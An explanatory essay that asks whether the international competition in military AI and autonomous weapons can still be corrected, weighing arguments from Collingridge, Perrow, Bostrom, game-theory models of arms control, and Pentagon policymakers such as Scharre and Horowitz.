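# Whether AI-enabled military competition has become uncorrectable

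## What it would mean for an arms competition to become uncorrectable

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to automate work that once took human judgment, such as sorting intelligence, planning supply, probing computer networks, proposing targets and, in some weapons, choosing what to attack. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) lists the United States, China, Russia, South Korea, Britain and France as the leading investors, with further efforts in India, Israel and Japan. Each of these states develops military AI partly because the others do. Some observers fear that this competition has passed a point after which nobody can notice, stop and reverse its harmful results in time. Others think that treaties, engineering fixes and hotlines still work, and some doubt that there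 is any single such point.

"Competition" is a safer word here than "race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in defence spending, meaning above 10 percent a year in real terms, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. Modernising forces to keep up with a rival is not enough to meet that definition. States can compete in AI, and harm each other by doing so, while their defence spending grows at ordinary rates.

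### From homing torpedoes to targeting software

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It works like a mousetrap, which someone baits and places but which closes on whatever steps on the plate. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026. A drone that a pilot steers remotely, and that fires only when the pilot decides, is not an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons also don't have to use AI. Maas and colleagues trace weapons that need no guidance after launch back to the sound-seeking torpedoes of the Second World War, and dozens of navies have for years relied on fully autonomous guns as a last defence against missiles.

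A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. Satellite navigation works similarly. It suggests a turn that the driver can refuse, though few drivers do on an unfamiliar road. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Israeli forces in Gaza reportedly used several such systems to generate targets, and analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

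Human involvement comes in degrees. A person in a car may steer, sit with hands ready while the car steers itself, or ride as a passenger in a driverless taxi. Similarly, military writers speak of a human "in the loop" who approves each attack, "on the loop" who watches and can interrupt, or "out of the loop". These labels don't specify what the person can actually do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a reviewer's role is only a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene, and some means of changing the outcome.

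Much military AI does routine work. During the Gulf War of 1991, the US military used a program called DART to schedule its logistics, and the Pentagon's research agency claimed that it had repaid thirty years of investment in AI. If such a program sends spare parts to the wrong port, the military can redirect them. The worry about uncorrectable harm applies to a narrower set of systems, those closely involved in using force or deciding to use it.

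### A threshold without a settled name

A military competition crosses the threshold of uncorrectability when its harmful results become irreversible before anyone able to stop them does so. The phrase is not an established term, and no author appears to apply it to arms competitions. The nearest existing term is "battlefield singularity", a tipping point at which war becomes too fast and complex for people to keep up. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, discusses it in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The term concerns the conduct of fighting and does not address whether states could later repair the damage or change what they build. Intriligator and Brito 's earlier work offers a related formal approach. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recounts that in 1984 they recast the arms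 race in terms of stability regions, asking when the accumulation of weapons carries rivals across a threshold and when it settles into an equilibrium.

Whether an arms competition can be corrected is a separate question from how much harm it may cause. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions. They judged in 2023 that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it in the near term, and that AI in and around nuclear forces had a much higher potential to do so. Neither judgment shows whether anyone could correct the harm. A hugely destructive arsenal may remain for decades under commanders who can stand it down, while no government can recall a cheap drone design that any armed group can copy, even though it may kill far fewer people.

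An uncorrectable competition is also different from an unregulated one. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews points out, but states have no protocol dedicated to them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Rules can also fail. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022), a Washington think tank, found that the ban on permanently blinding lasers had worked remarkably well, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities brought no lasting restraint. And an air force can correct a fault without a treaty, for example by grounding a faulty drone.

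Political leaders mostly talk about the fear of losing. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Trump told a reporter in September 2026, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. A state loses relative to a rival, but an uncorrectable competition would constrain the winner too, since a state can come out ahead and still be unable to undo what it started. The fear of losing is still connected to the problem of correction, because it gives a government a reason to refuse remedies.

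### Collingridge, Perrow and Bostrom

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of science and technology David Collingridge, is a classic statement of the idea that a technology can become uncorrectable. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge used the example of the car, whose design and use people could easily have changed in 1908, before anyone could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. Today the damage is well known, but whole societies are organised around driving. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control and doubted that better forecasting would solve it. He advised preferring decisions that are "highly corrigible", meaning that mistakes do little damage and people can discover and repair them quickly and at little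 expense.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, set out Collingridge's argument that technologies become entrenched as other things come to depend on them, and that long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure make them slow to change. By these indicators, a small drone running updatable software is easier to correct than a missile submarine, which counts against assuming that AI must be the harder case. But Collingridge also named competition, including between nation-states, as an obstacle in itself, because rivals come to compete at perfecting one line of development and stop examining the alternatives. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners who fear a shortage build extra supply, consumers adjust to it, and the resulting demand seems to vindicate the forecast. Military planners who assume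 the worst about a rival's secret progress can produce the rival they feared in much the same way.

The philosopher Marvin Croy argued in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that nobody can decide how much to sacrifice for corrigibility without some forecast of how severe the mistakes will be, which is the knowledge that Collingridge said people lack. Croy added that when time is short, as in the race to the moon, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. A defence ministry would say the same about AI. The objection explains why sensible people in a competition keep choosing the less correctable option, though it does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma.

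Collingridge had years and decades in mind. For seconds and hours, the relevant author is the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some technical systems will suffer serious accidents however carefully people run them. He attributed this to the combination of interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, which *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes him as defining by the absence of "slack or buffer or give between two items". Cars travelling bumper to bumper are tightly coupled because if one driver brakes, the car behind hits them. According to *Normal Accidents*, a tightly coupled system allows no delays, its steps follow a fixed sequence, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those that designers deliberately built in. Safety researchers dispute the theory, and *Beyond Normal Accidents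 and High Reliability* proposes a systems approach in its place, but the description of coupling is useful even to someone who rejects Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. The physicist Christopher Chyba applies it to weapons in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020), where he asks of any new military technology whether its interactions could run too fast for people to intervene, so that a misreading ends in nuclear use.

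The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers an explanation of why no higher authority intervenes, which Collingridge and Perrow do not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are at stake. There is also a large population of actors with varied motives, many of them driven substantially by self-interest and some willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology this condition makes devastation extremely likely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity or a comparably severe economic collapse. Bostrom leaves open whether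 the hypothesis is true. One case Bostrom considers is a military technology that rewards whoever strikes first. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes, although a vulnerability may close again if someone develops an affordable protection.

### The correction loop

Put together, these ideas allow a more exact statement. Correcting a harm takes four steps: somebody must notice it, trace its cause, decide on a remedy and carry the remedy out. The time for the whole loop is the sum

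T_correct = T_notice + T_attribute + T_decide + T_implement

Let T_harm be the time from the start of the same harmful process until its damage is irreversible. Correction requires that T_correct be less than T_harm, that a remedy exist, and that the actors who hold the remedy be willing to use it. This formulation is a new synthesis. The closest published concept is what Sienicki and Sienicki call control lag, in which consequential changes to AI systems come faster than anyone can assess and respond to them. They caution that a lag does not by itself mean that safeguards fail, and the same is true here. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the operator may hold back deployment until a response is ready.

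As an example with invented numbers, suppose that software on a patrol vessel mistakes fishing boats for attackers. The crew need four minutes to notice that something is wrong, ten to trace the error to the software, five to obtain an order and one to switch the system off, for a total of twenty minutes. If the commander on the other side would take an hour to fire back, the crew finish with forty minutes to spare. If the other side's software fires back in two minutes, the crew would be eight minutes late even if they halved the time of every step. An alarm that alerted them instantly would save only the four minutes they took to notice.

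Real cases illustrate each term. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that in a US Navy test, a drone boat capsized a tug after three minutes out of human control, which is a small T_harm. Rescuers saved the captain. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov performed the noticing step in 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles and he reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds. Tracing the cause can fail altogether. According to Hehir, when the US defence department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Deciding can be slow. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they gave their expert group another two years.

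The sum is a simplification because steps can overlap. An operator may cut the power first and look for the cause afterwards, and an automatic pause removes most of the loop. T_correct is therefore closer to an upper limit than a fixed quantity. Both times are ranges that nobody knows exactly in advance.

Speed also does not help where the other two conditions fail. Bostrom's remark about un-inventing describes a case where no remedy exists, because a government can restrict the use of a public design but cannot withdraw the knowledge. Unwillingness to use a remedy is more common. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control, the main remedy that others propose. They write that states are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. Anyone who shares their view of arms control would consider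 it sound policy to refuse it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the same refusal as a social dilemma, in which each party does best by pressing on whatever the others do, but all end up worse off. It rates the governance of breakthrough AI as structurally harder than historical arms control.

### How spread, coupling and pace change the sum

Diffusion, the spread of a capability to more states, armed groups and uses, mainly affects the last step, carrying out an agreement. Two governments can do this by instructing their defence ministries, but that is not enough when the capability has spread to forty governments and an unknown number of militias, any of which may refuse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that armed forces in smaller wars develop AI capabilities under pressure, after which the capabilities spread and rivals feel obliged to match them. It cautions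 that its two claims, that such wars speed the spread and that the spread feeds racing between great powers, are not equally well supported. Chyba notes, however, that when a technology spreads quickly, the advantage of having it first may shrink, and with it some of the reason to hurry.

Coupling shortens T_harm. When a person reads a report, doubts it and telephones someone, hours pass before a mistake does any harm. Those hours disappear when one side's sensor triggers the other side's launcher. The usual historical example of losing them is the mobilisation timetables of 1914. Perrow's list suggests that coupling also limits how operators can intervene, because a system with only one way to reach its goal leaves them few ways to stop it short of shutting it down.

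Acceleration makes correction harder even when T_harm is long. If a new generation of a weapon arrives every two years and states need five to agree on a limit and put it into force, the limit will cover equipment that has already left service. Chyba raises the same possibility for treaties, that a technology may advance faster than states can negotiate rules for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the problem more generally. Technology may speed up while people and institutions do not, which is equivalent to slowing the people down. At a tenfold speed-up, they would in effect be awake for an hour and forty minutes a day, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, wrote that if the decision had been forced within 24 hours, it would have been quite different and far riskier. But a rule that forbids an effect,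 such as blinding people permanently, can outlast many generations of the device that causes it.

### Two levels and three regimes

The correction loop runs at two levels. Incident-level correction stops an error within a single crisis or engagement, over seconds to days. Competition-level correction changes what states build and field, over months to decades. Strategists have long made a similar distinction between crisis stability, which holds when states in a crisis do not escalate to nuclear use, and arms race stability, which holds when states have reasons to avoid action-reaction cycles in their deployments. Chyba treats both as parts of strategic stability and observes that a single technology can strengthen stability in some respects and weaken it in others.

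States may be able to stop individual crises without being able to limit the arms buildup, or the reverse, so success at one is poor evidence that they can do the other. Officers with a good hotline may defuse every clash between two drone fleets while both fleets double in size each year, and their success may even remove the pressure to limit that growth. In the opposite case, a treaty caps the number of systems, but those that remain react to each other within seconds, leaving officers little time to stop a false alarm from escalating.

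A regime here means a lasting condition of a society's arms competition. In a correctable regime, people find out why systems fail, and states usually correct faults in both their equipment and their rules before the damage is permanent. In a strained regime, correction works only in some domains or only after long delay. For example, a society might be able to stop a misfiring ship's gun within seconds but need decades to limit a class of drones, while many people die whom a faster process would have saved. In an uncorrectable regime, irreversible harm regularly comes before correction, no remedy exists, or those who hold the remedy will not use it, and there is no prospect of this changing.

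Neither a single disaster nor a single narrow escape determines which regime a society is in. The uncorrectable regime also need not be permanent. Bostrom points out that vulnerabilities can close, so a new defence or institution might restore correction later, though not for those already harmed. The regimes are difficult to tell apart beforehand because T_harm is certain only once it has run out, and until then observers must rely on indirect evidence such as statistical warning signs. Croy's reply to Collingridge offers some help by arguing that, with most technologies, people are somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and can predict effects by degrees.

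## The case that the threshold has been crossed

People who think that states have already crossed the threshold argue mainly from the incentives that states face, since nobody can measure in advance how much time is left. The strongest version of their argument, assembled from several works, has five premises and a conclusion:

1. No state can afford to hold back alone, because its rivals would gain an advantage over it.
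2. No state can verify that its rivals are holding back.
3. Nobody can separate military AI from civilian AI, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.
4. The tools have already spread to more governments, companies and armed groups than any agreement could bind.
5. Military systems act faster than people can review what they do.
6. Therefore no available actor can reverse the course of the competition.

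The premise about speed concerns whether individual incidents can be corrected. The other four concern whether the competition itself can be, and the conclusion depends mostly on them, because governments could agree to slow their systems down if speed were the only problem.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the premise about holding back as a formula. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.) A state's security is U = m_own − ψ × m_rival, where m is AI capability and ψ is a positive number that measures the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, each has a security of zero. If one then pauses for safety work while the other climbs to 12, the security of the state that paused falls to −2. The paper adds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future.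 But the formula builds in much of its conclusion, because it leaves out accidents and escalation and so treats falling behind as the only danger in a race.

Hehir argues that the faster integrated systems operate, the harder it is for people to detect errors and correct course. Companies also cannot easily step in where governments do not. The AI company Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its models, and according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the resulting dispute boosted start-ups that want to build such models into weapons.

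### Eight comparisons with earlier arms control

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (December 2025) gives the fullest support for the premises about verification, separation and spread. It compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, on which states reached substantial though imperfect agreements, and finds AI worse suited to such agreements on all eight dimensions it considers.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
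|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Possible, by enrichment level | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Software, which inspectors cannot observe |
| Cost to reputation | High | High | Low, since leading brings prestige |
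| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military only | Military only | Military and economic |

The difficulty of separating civilian from military use matters most. The paper calls it the decisive barrier because a nation that stopped military AI would also have to stop the AI its economy depends on. For example, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target using a general-purpose Nvidia chip. But the table counts this difficulty three times, because the rows on strategic value and motives also depend on the fact that AI serves both armies and economies. The row on substitutes adds little, since a technology without substitutes will necessarily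 have high strategic value.

The paper describes military and civilian AI as identical technologies in "different deployment contexts", but it also does not consider that a rule can restrict one context and not the other. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was the gas used in the first large chemical attack, in 1915, and states banned it as a weapon while keeping its civilian uses. A similar rule for AI would leave civilian research alone, but every state would still be able to break it at short notice.

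Verification and barriers to entry are separate problems. Older treaties dealt with tanks, aircraft and missiles that inspectors could see and count, as a commentary in Common Dreams points out, while a developer can copy a trained model in an instant and train another in secret. The paper's rating of entry barriers as low is more doubtful. It fits a cheap drone running a free model, but the paper itself puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists chip factories, lithography machines and electricity among the limits on the race. Few actors have these, and they are hard to hide.

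The remaining two rows, on prestige and time, are weaker. The leading AI laboratories enjoy prestige, but machines that pick people to kill have drawn condemnation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called such killing "morally repugnant", according to Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots*. The paper dates the control of chemical weapons from 1925 to 1993, but the Geneva Protocol banned their use at the start of that period, and a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 had already banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases. States did not need decades to agree on a first rule, although the 1899 ban failed to prevent the gas attack of 1915.

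The paper's subject is also AGI and whatever lies beyond it, rather than today's weapons. It scores coordination problems from 10 to 10,000 on each of five conditions (the number of actors, the harm they do each other, the temptation to defect, the shared loss and the difficulty of enforcement) and takes the geometric mean. AGI scores 3,981 and nuclear rivalry 1,000, a factor of about four, although the abstract describes the difference as orders of magnitude. A footnote puts today's AI competition at about 1,000, the same as nuclear rivalry, but the paper's own formula gives 1,585. Under the paper's criteria, a verified voluntary pause of a year by the major actors would count as evidence against its framework. The paper describes coordination as very difficult but not impossible, which is too weak a conclusion to establish that the threshold has been crossed.

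### A decaying order

Earlier agreements also had institutions to support them. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Charles Ferguson, 2026) describes the US-led order of the nuclear age, which included the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, export controls, early-warning systems and US-Soviet treaties with ways of checking compliance. Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary director, considers this order remarkably successful, since few states acquired nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. He says it has been crumbling as the West declines and China rises, leaving military power spread across many countries and even private companies. One of his examples is the 2015 agreement constraining Iran's nuclear programme, which the first Trump administration abandoned.

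He doubts that even a healthy order could cope with AI weapons. Their components, such as 3D printers, drone designs, explosives, graphics chips and open-source models, are easy to conceal and "unlikely ever to be fully controlled", even if the major powers tried. A treaty against lethal AI drones would need universal compliance, and he calls reliable verification nearly impossible because states can hide or falsify software and training data. He also argues that even with better inspection technology, the major powers would see each other's inspectors as possible spies, because they spend heavily on breaking into each other's AI systems.

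Even so, Charles Ferguson concedes that the United States and China may cooperate to stop AI models from accidentally starting a war or helping terrorists, which would be a limited correction. He also believes that AI strongly favours major powers, because large drone forces will depend on mass production and huge data centres. If he is right, restraint by a few states matters far more than restraint by the many militias with drones. He urges the West to arm faster and discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which gives readers some reason to be cautious about his rejection of arms control.

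Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a report from the Global Challenges Foundation, makes the bolder claim that AI in military decision-making "has already transformed the character of warfare and international relations" because its speed is sidelining human judgment. The main evidence is that major powers now use decision-support systems in the field. The more alarming scenario, in which machines fight wars too fast for people to do anything but watch, is a prediction of what might happen. A very large change can also still be reversible. Garcia says that growing dependence on these systems makes reversal difficult and that the window for governing them "is closing", then recommends transparency, legal accountability and confidence-building between states.

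### Crossed, or only near

Many public warnings likewise place the threshold just ahead. Guterres said in July 2026 that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines coexist. In November the International Committee of the Red Cross and several rights groups warned that it would soon be too late to bring autonomous weapons back under control, as the Hungarian news site Qubit reported in *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* named 2026 as the time to act, and that year is nearly over. Such warnings are poor evidence for either side, because the people who issue them can always move the date, and campaigners have a reason to say there is still time whether or not they believe it.

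Niall Ferguson seems to think the competition can still be corrected, although he describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, limited only by money and physical constraints. He argues for a rapid move to détente, a deliberate easing of tension, based on AI arms control. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits during the Cold War until it had caught up, but that China has a reason to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore exposed to a pre-emptive American attack. He wants the two governments to use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software.

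This proposal makes sense only if correction is still possible. It may not be possible for much longer, since Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. The two Fergusons agree that very little controls the competition today, but disagree about whether Washington and Beijing could still agree to control it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and three ways of changing it

Game theorists study this kind of disagreement with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-party social dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, applies it to a defence minister negotiating with a rival state over autonomous strike drones. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives payoffs for a race to AGI that fit the drone case equally well. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

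| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers mainly as a ranking, so the calculations that follow are only illustrations.

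The table describes a single encounter, but rival states deal with each other year after year. Each can promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other cheats. Cheating then gains 1 point in the first year and loses 1 point in every later year. If a state values each year at a fraction d of the year before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), so cheating brings no net gain once d is at least one half. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rejects this solution because it requires patient players, infinite repetition and perfectly observable actions. But the repetition need not be infinite, as long as another round always remains likely. A better objection is that one successful round of cheating could give the cheater permanent dominance and so end the game. This is a serious worry with AGI but less plausible with drones, because product cycles in Ukraine now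 last only weeks, according to Charles Ferguson, which leaves little time to exploit a lead.

Verification lowers the expected gain from cheating. Suppose that a rival detects cheating in time with probability q and then races too. The cheater can expect 4 − 2q, which is no better than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint once q reaches one half. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) solves a similar game for a pause in advanced AI development, with payoffs of 3.2 for successful cheating, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for mutual racing and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. There, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. Supporters of the case for a crossed threshold therefore have to show that the chance of timely detection is below a third or a half, depending on the payoffs, and not just that inspectors would miss some violations.

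Gan's model also shows how such an agreement can fail. At that level of detection, a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the time the weaker side would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 months after two years. In the main example, adequate monitoring costs more than the states are willing to pay after month 18.9, and if monitoring were twice as expensive, they would never agree at all. Throughout, it remains a stable outcome for both sides to race. The payoffs are assumptions, and the model leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that verification would make a large secret lead harder to build, but warns that an agreement becomes unstable if states think a sudden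 defection is plausible.

The effect of shared fear depends on which payoff it changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. Racing is the better choice at either value, so fear of a race does not by itself prevent one. But the change does lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, from a half to a third. If mutual racing were worth less than 0, the best reply to a racing rival would be to hold back, and each side would try to scare the other into yielding, as in the game of chicken.

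Raising the value of restraint helps more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has benefits of its own. If these raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With mutual racing worth 1, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) notes that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped win public support for arms control. It also observes that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would help the other, and that kind of fear makes racing more attractive.

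All these games have two players, which is why the premise about spread matters. If forty states each had an independent 98 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only about 45 percent. Whether one violation ruins the agreement depends on how much the violator gains. A state cannot safely hold back if falling behind does lasting damage, but tools that are cheap and easy to copy rarely give anyone a lasting lead. The most advanced models may give such a lead but remain in few hands, while cheap drones may spread everywhere without giving one. The argument would then have to succeed separately for each technology, even though one of its premises, either wide spread or lasting damage, would not hold in each case.

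## The case that the competition can still be corrected

People who think that the competition is still correctable accept that states compete hard over military AI. Their argument starts from how armed forces take up new technology and what they want from it:

1. AI is a general technology, and its military use depends on organisations that change slowly.
2. States want weapons they can control.
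3. People still make the gravest decisions, above all whether to use nuclear weapons.
4. Partial limits on weapons have worked without total bans.
5. Therefore correction is still available.

Organisations move slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes. States also have a reason to correct the competition, because they want to keep control, and they can use partial limits to do it. Governments could therefore correct the competition, but they may still choose not to.

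Most of the argument comes from Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, two Americans who shaped Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre's team wrote the policy, and Horowitz oversaw the office that later rewrote it, as Schneider notes in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Both know firsthand how slowly the Pentagon moves, though both also have some stake in the idea that rules like theirs work.

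### Scharre on arms races

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argues that AI is not a weapon. He compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed armies by changing whole economies. Wallace's definition of an arms race requires at least two states to increase their spending abnormally at the same time, in response to each other's forces rather than for domestic reasons. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet these last two conditions, but finds that they do not meet the spending condition, since AI research took only about 0.7 percent of the US defence budget in 2020.

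That figure is a share, but Wallace's test concerns a rate of growth. An item can be less than 1 percent of a budget and still double every year. The test also applies to defence spending as a whole, and the Pentagon's proposed budget for 2027 is $1.5 trillion, about twice that of 2020, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The test might give a different result today.

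Scharre makes a better point when he describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Even at ordinary levels of spending, all of them can end up worse off, either because war becomes too fast to control or because they field systems before testing them properly. But Scharre also thinks states have their own reasons to avoid both outcomes, and that other states can strengthen those reasons, for example by being open about how they test.

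### A contest of adoption

Scharre now calls the rivalry an "adoption competition". In October 2025 he told Rodriguez that the US military was, by a charitable estimate, five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten. Battlefield advantage therefore depends on which military first learns to use the technology well, not on whether American laboratories are a year ahead of Chinese ones.

Scharre (2026) supports this with naval history in *Losing the War of the Future*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, but it put the air force in charge of naval aviation and fell behind Japan and the United States. More recently, the US Navy reduced a planned combat drone for its carriers to a refuelling tanker, because every drone on deck displaces a crewed fighter. Scharre believes the Navy did this to protect pilots' jobs.

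This affects whether states can correct the competition, because a weapon does its harm after a military fields it, which may be long after a laboratory makes it possible. If states need five years to agree on a rule, the rule is ready two years early when armed forces take seven years to bring a new capability into service, but four years late when they take one.

Scharre expects people to lose control over the pace of combat eventually, unless states prevent it. Today, machines control only narrow tasks such as defending a ship against incoming missiles. He told 80,000 Hours that their role could grow over several decades until swarms of drones fight along an entire front and commanders can only give general directions, like coaches on the sidelines.

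Scharre's own reporting since then makes the delay look less certain. By June 2026 the Pentagon had given three million people access to large language models and set up a monthly "barrier removal board" to waive rules that slow adoption. This doesn't refute his forecast, because giving office staff a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising an army around swarms. But militaries can move fast when they have to. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, Scharre writes, the US military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. A major war could remove the delay when states most needed it.

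Delay also helps only if somebody uses the time. In 2021 Scharre himself called sluggish bureaucracy "no defense" against poor testing, because a military can move slowly through one stage of a programme and rush another. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. This may explain why Scharre complains of slow adoption while Hehir complains that governments are racing to put AI into war without fully understanding its limits.

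The time has been used poorly so far. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a 2019 assessment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe. Since then, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. Congress may impose tighter controls. The Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on the Pentagon's use of AI, according to Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. If the rules become law, they will bind the US military without any rival's consent.

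### Why militaries want control

Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, "Militaries want their systems to work." A weapon with serious safety flaws is a bad weapon, whatever its owner thinks about ethics. Leaders also want to keep their options open as a conflict escalates, which gives them a reason not to hand decisions to a machine.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), people were in the loop both times, but automation contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion, although no treaty obliged it to.

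However, one such incident had not been enough, and the United States could bear the loss because it was winning easily. In its 2026 war with the United States, Iran launched more than 6,600 missiles and drones in 39 days, or about 170 a day. Commanders under such fire could hardly switch off their air defences to look for a fault.

Scharre told Rodriguez that the Chinese officers he has talked to are also sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it. He doubts the common claim in Washington that China will automate more readily because its leaders distrust their own people. He worries instead that the Chinese military may take more risks with untested systems because it feels behind.

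The argument from self-interest is weakest here. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions, but faster. A commander who prefers human judgement may still give it up to avoid losing.

Self-interest also protects against only some failures. Each side can test its own drones until they do exactly what their operators intend, but it cannot test how they will react to the enemy's drones, because rivals don't train together. Even if both sides' drones work as intended, the two sides could end up in a battle that neither controls.

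Militaries can still take chances with a weapon they want to work. The US programme to develop the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard because of pressure to stay on schedule. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Accidents accounted for nearly a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020, and Scharre describes such rates as business as usual.

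### Who makes the gravest decisions

Horowitz and Kahn divide a military operation into three stages: deciding to start it, choosing targets, and using particular weapons. Decision-support systems are used in the second stage. People then pass the targets they approve to weapon operators, whose weapons may be more or less autonomous.

Horowitz notes that the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control nuclear weapons. These are statements of policy, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the countries follow them. Scharre finds it unclear what the American commitment means in practice, and wants the military to define which uses of AI the commitment rules out.

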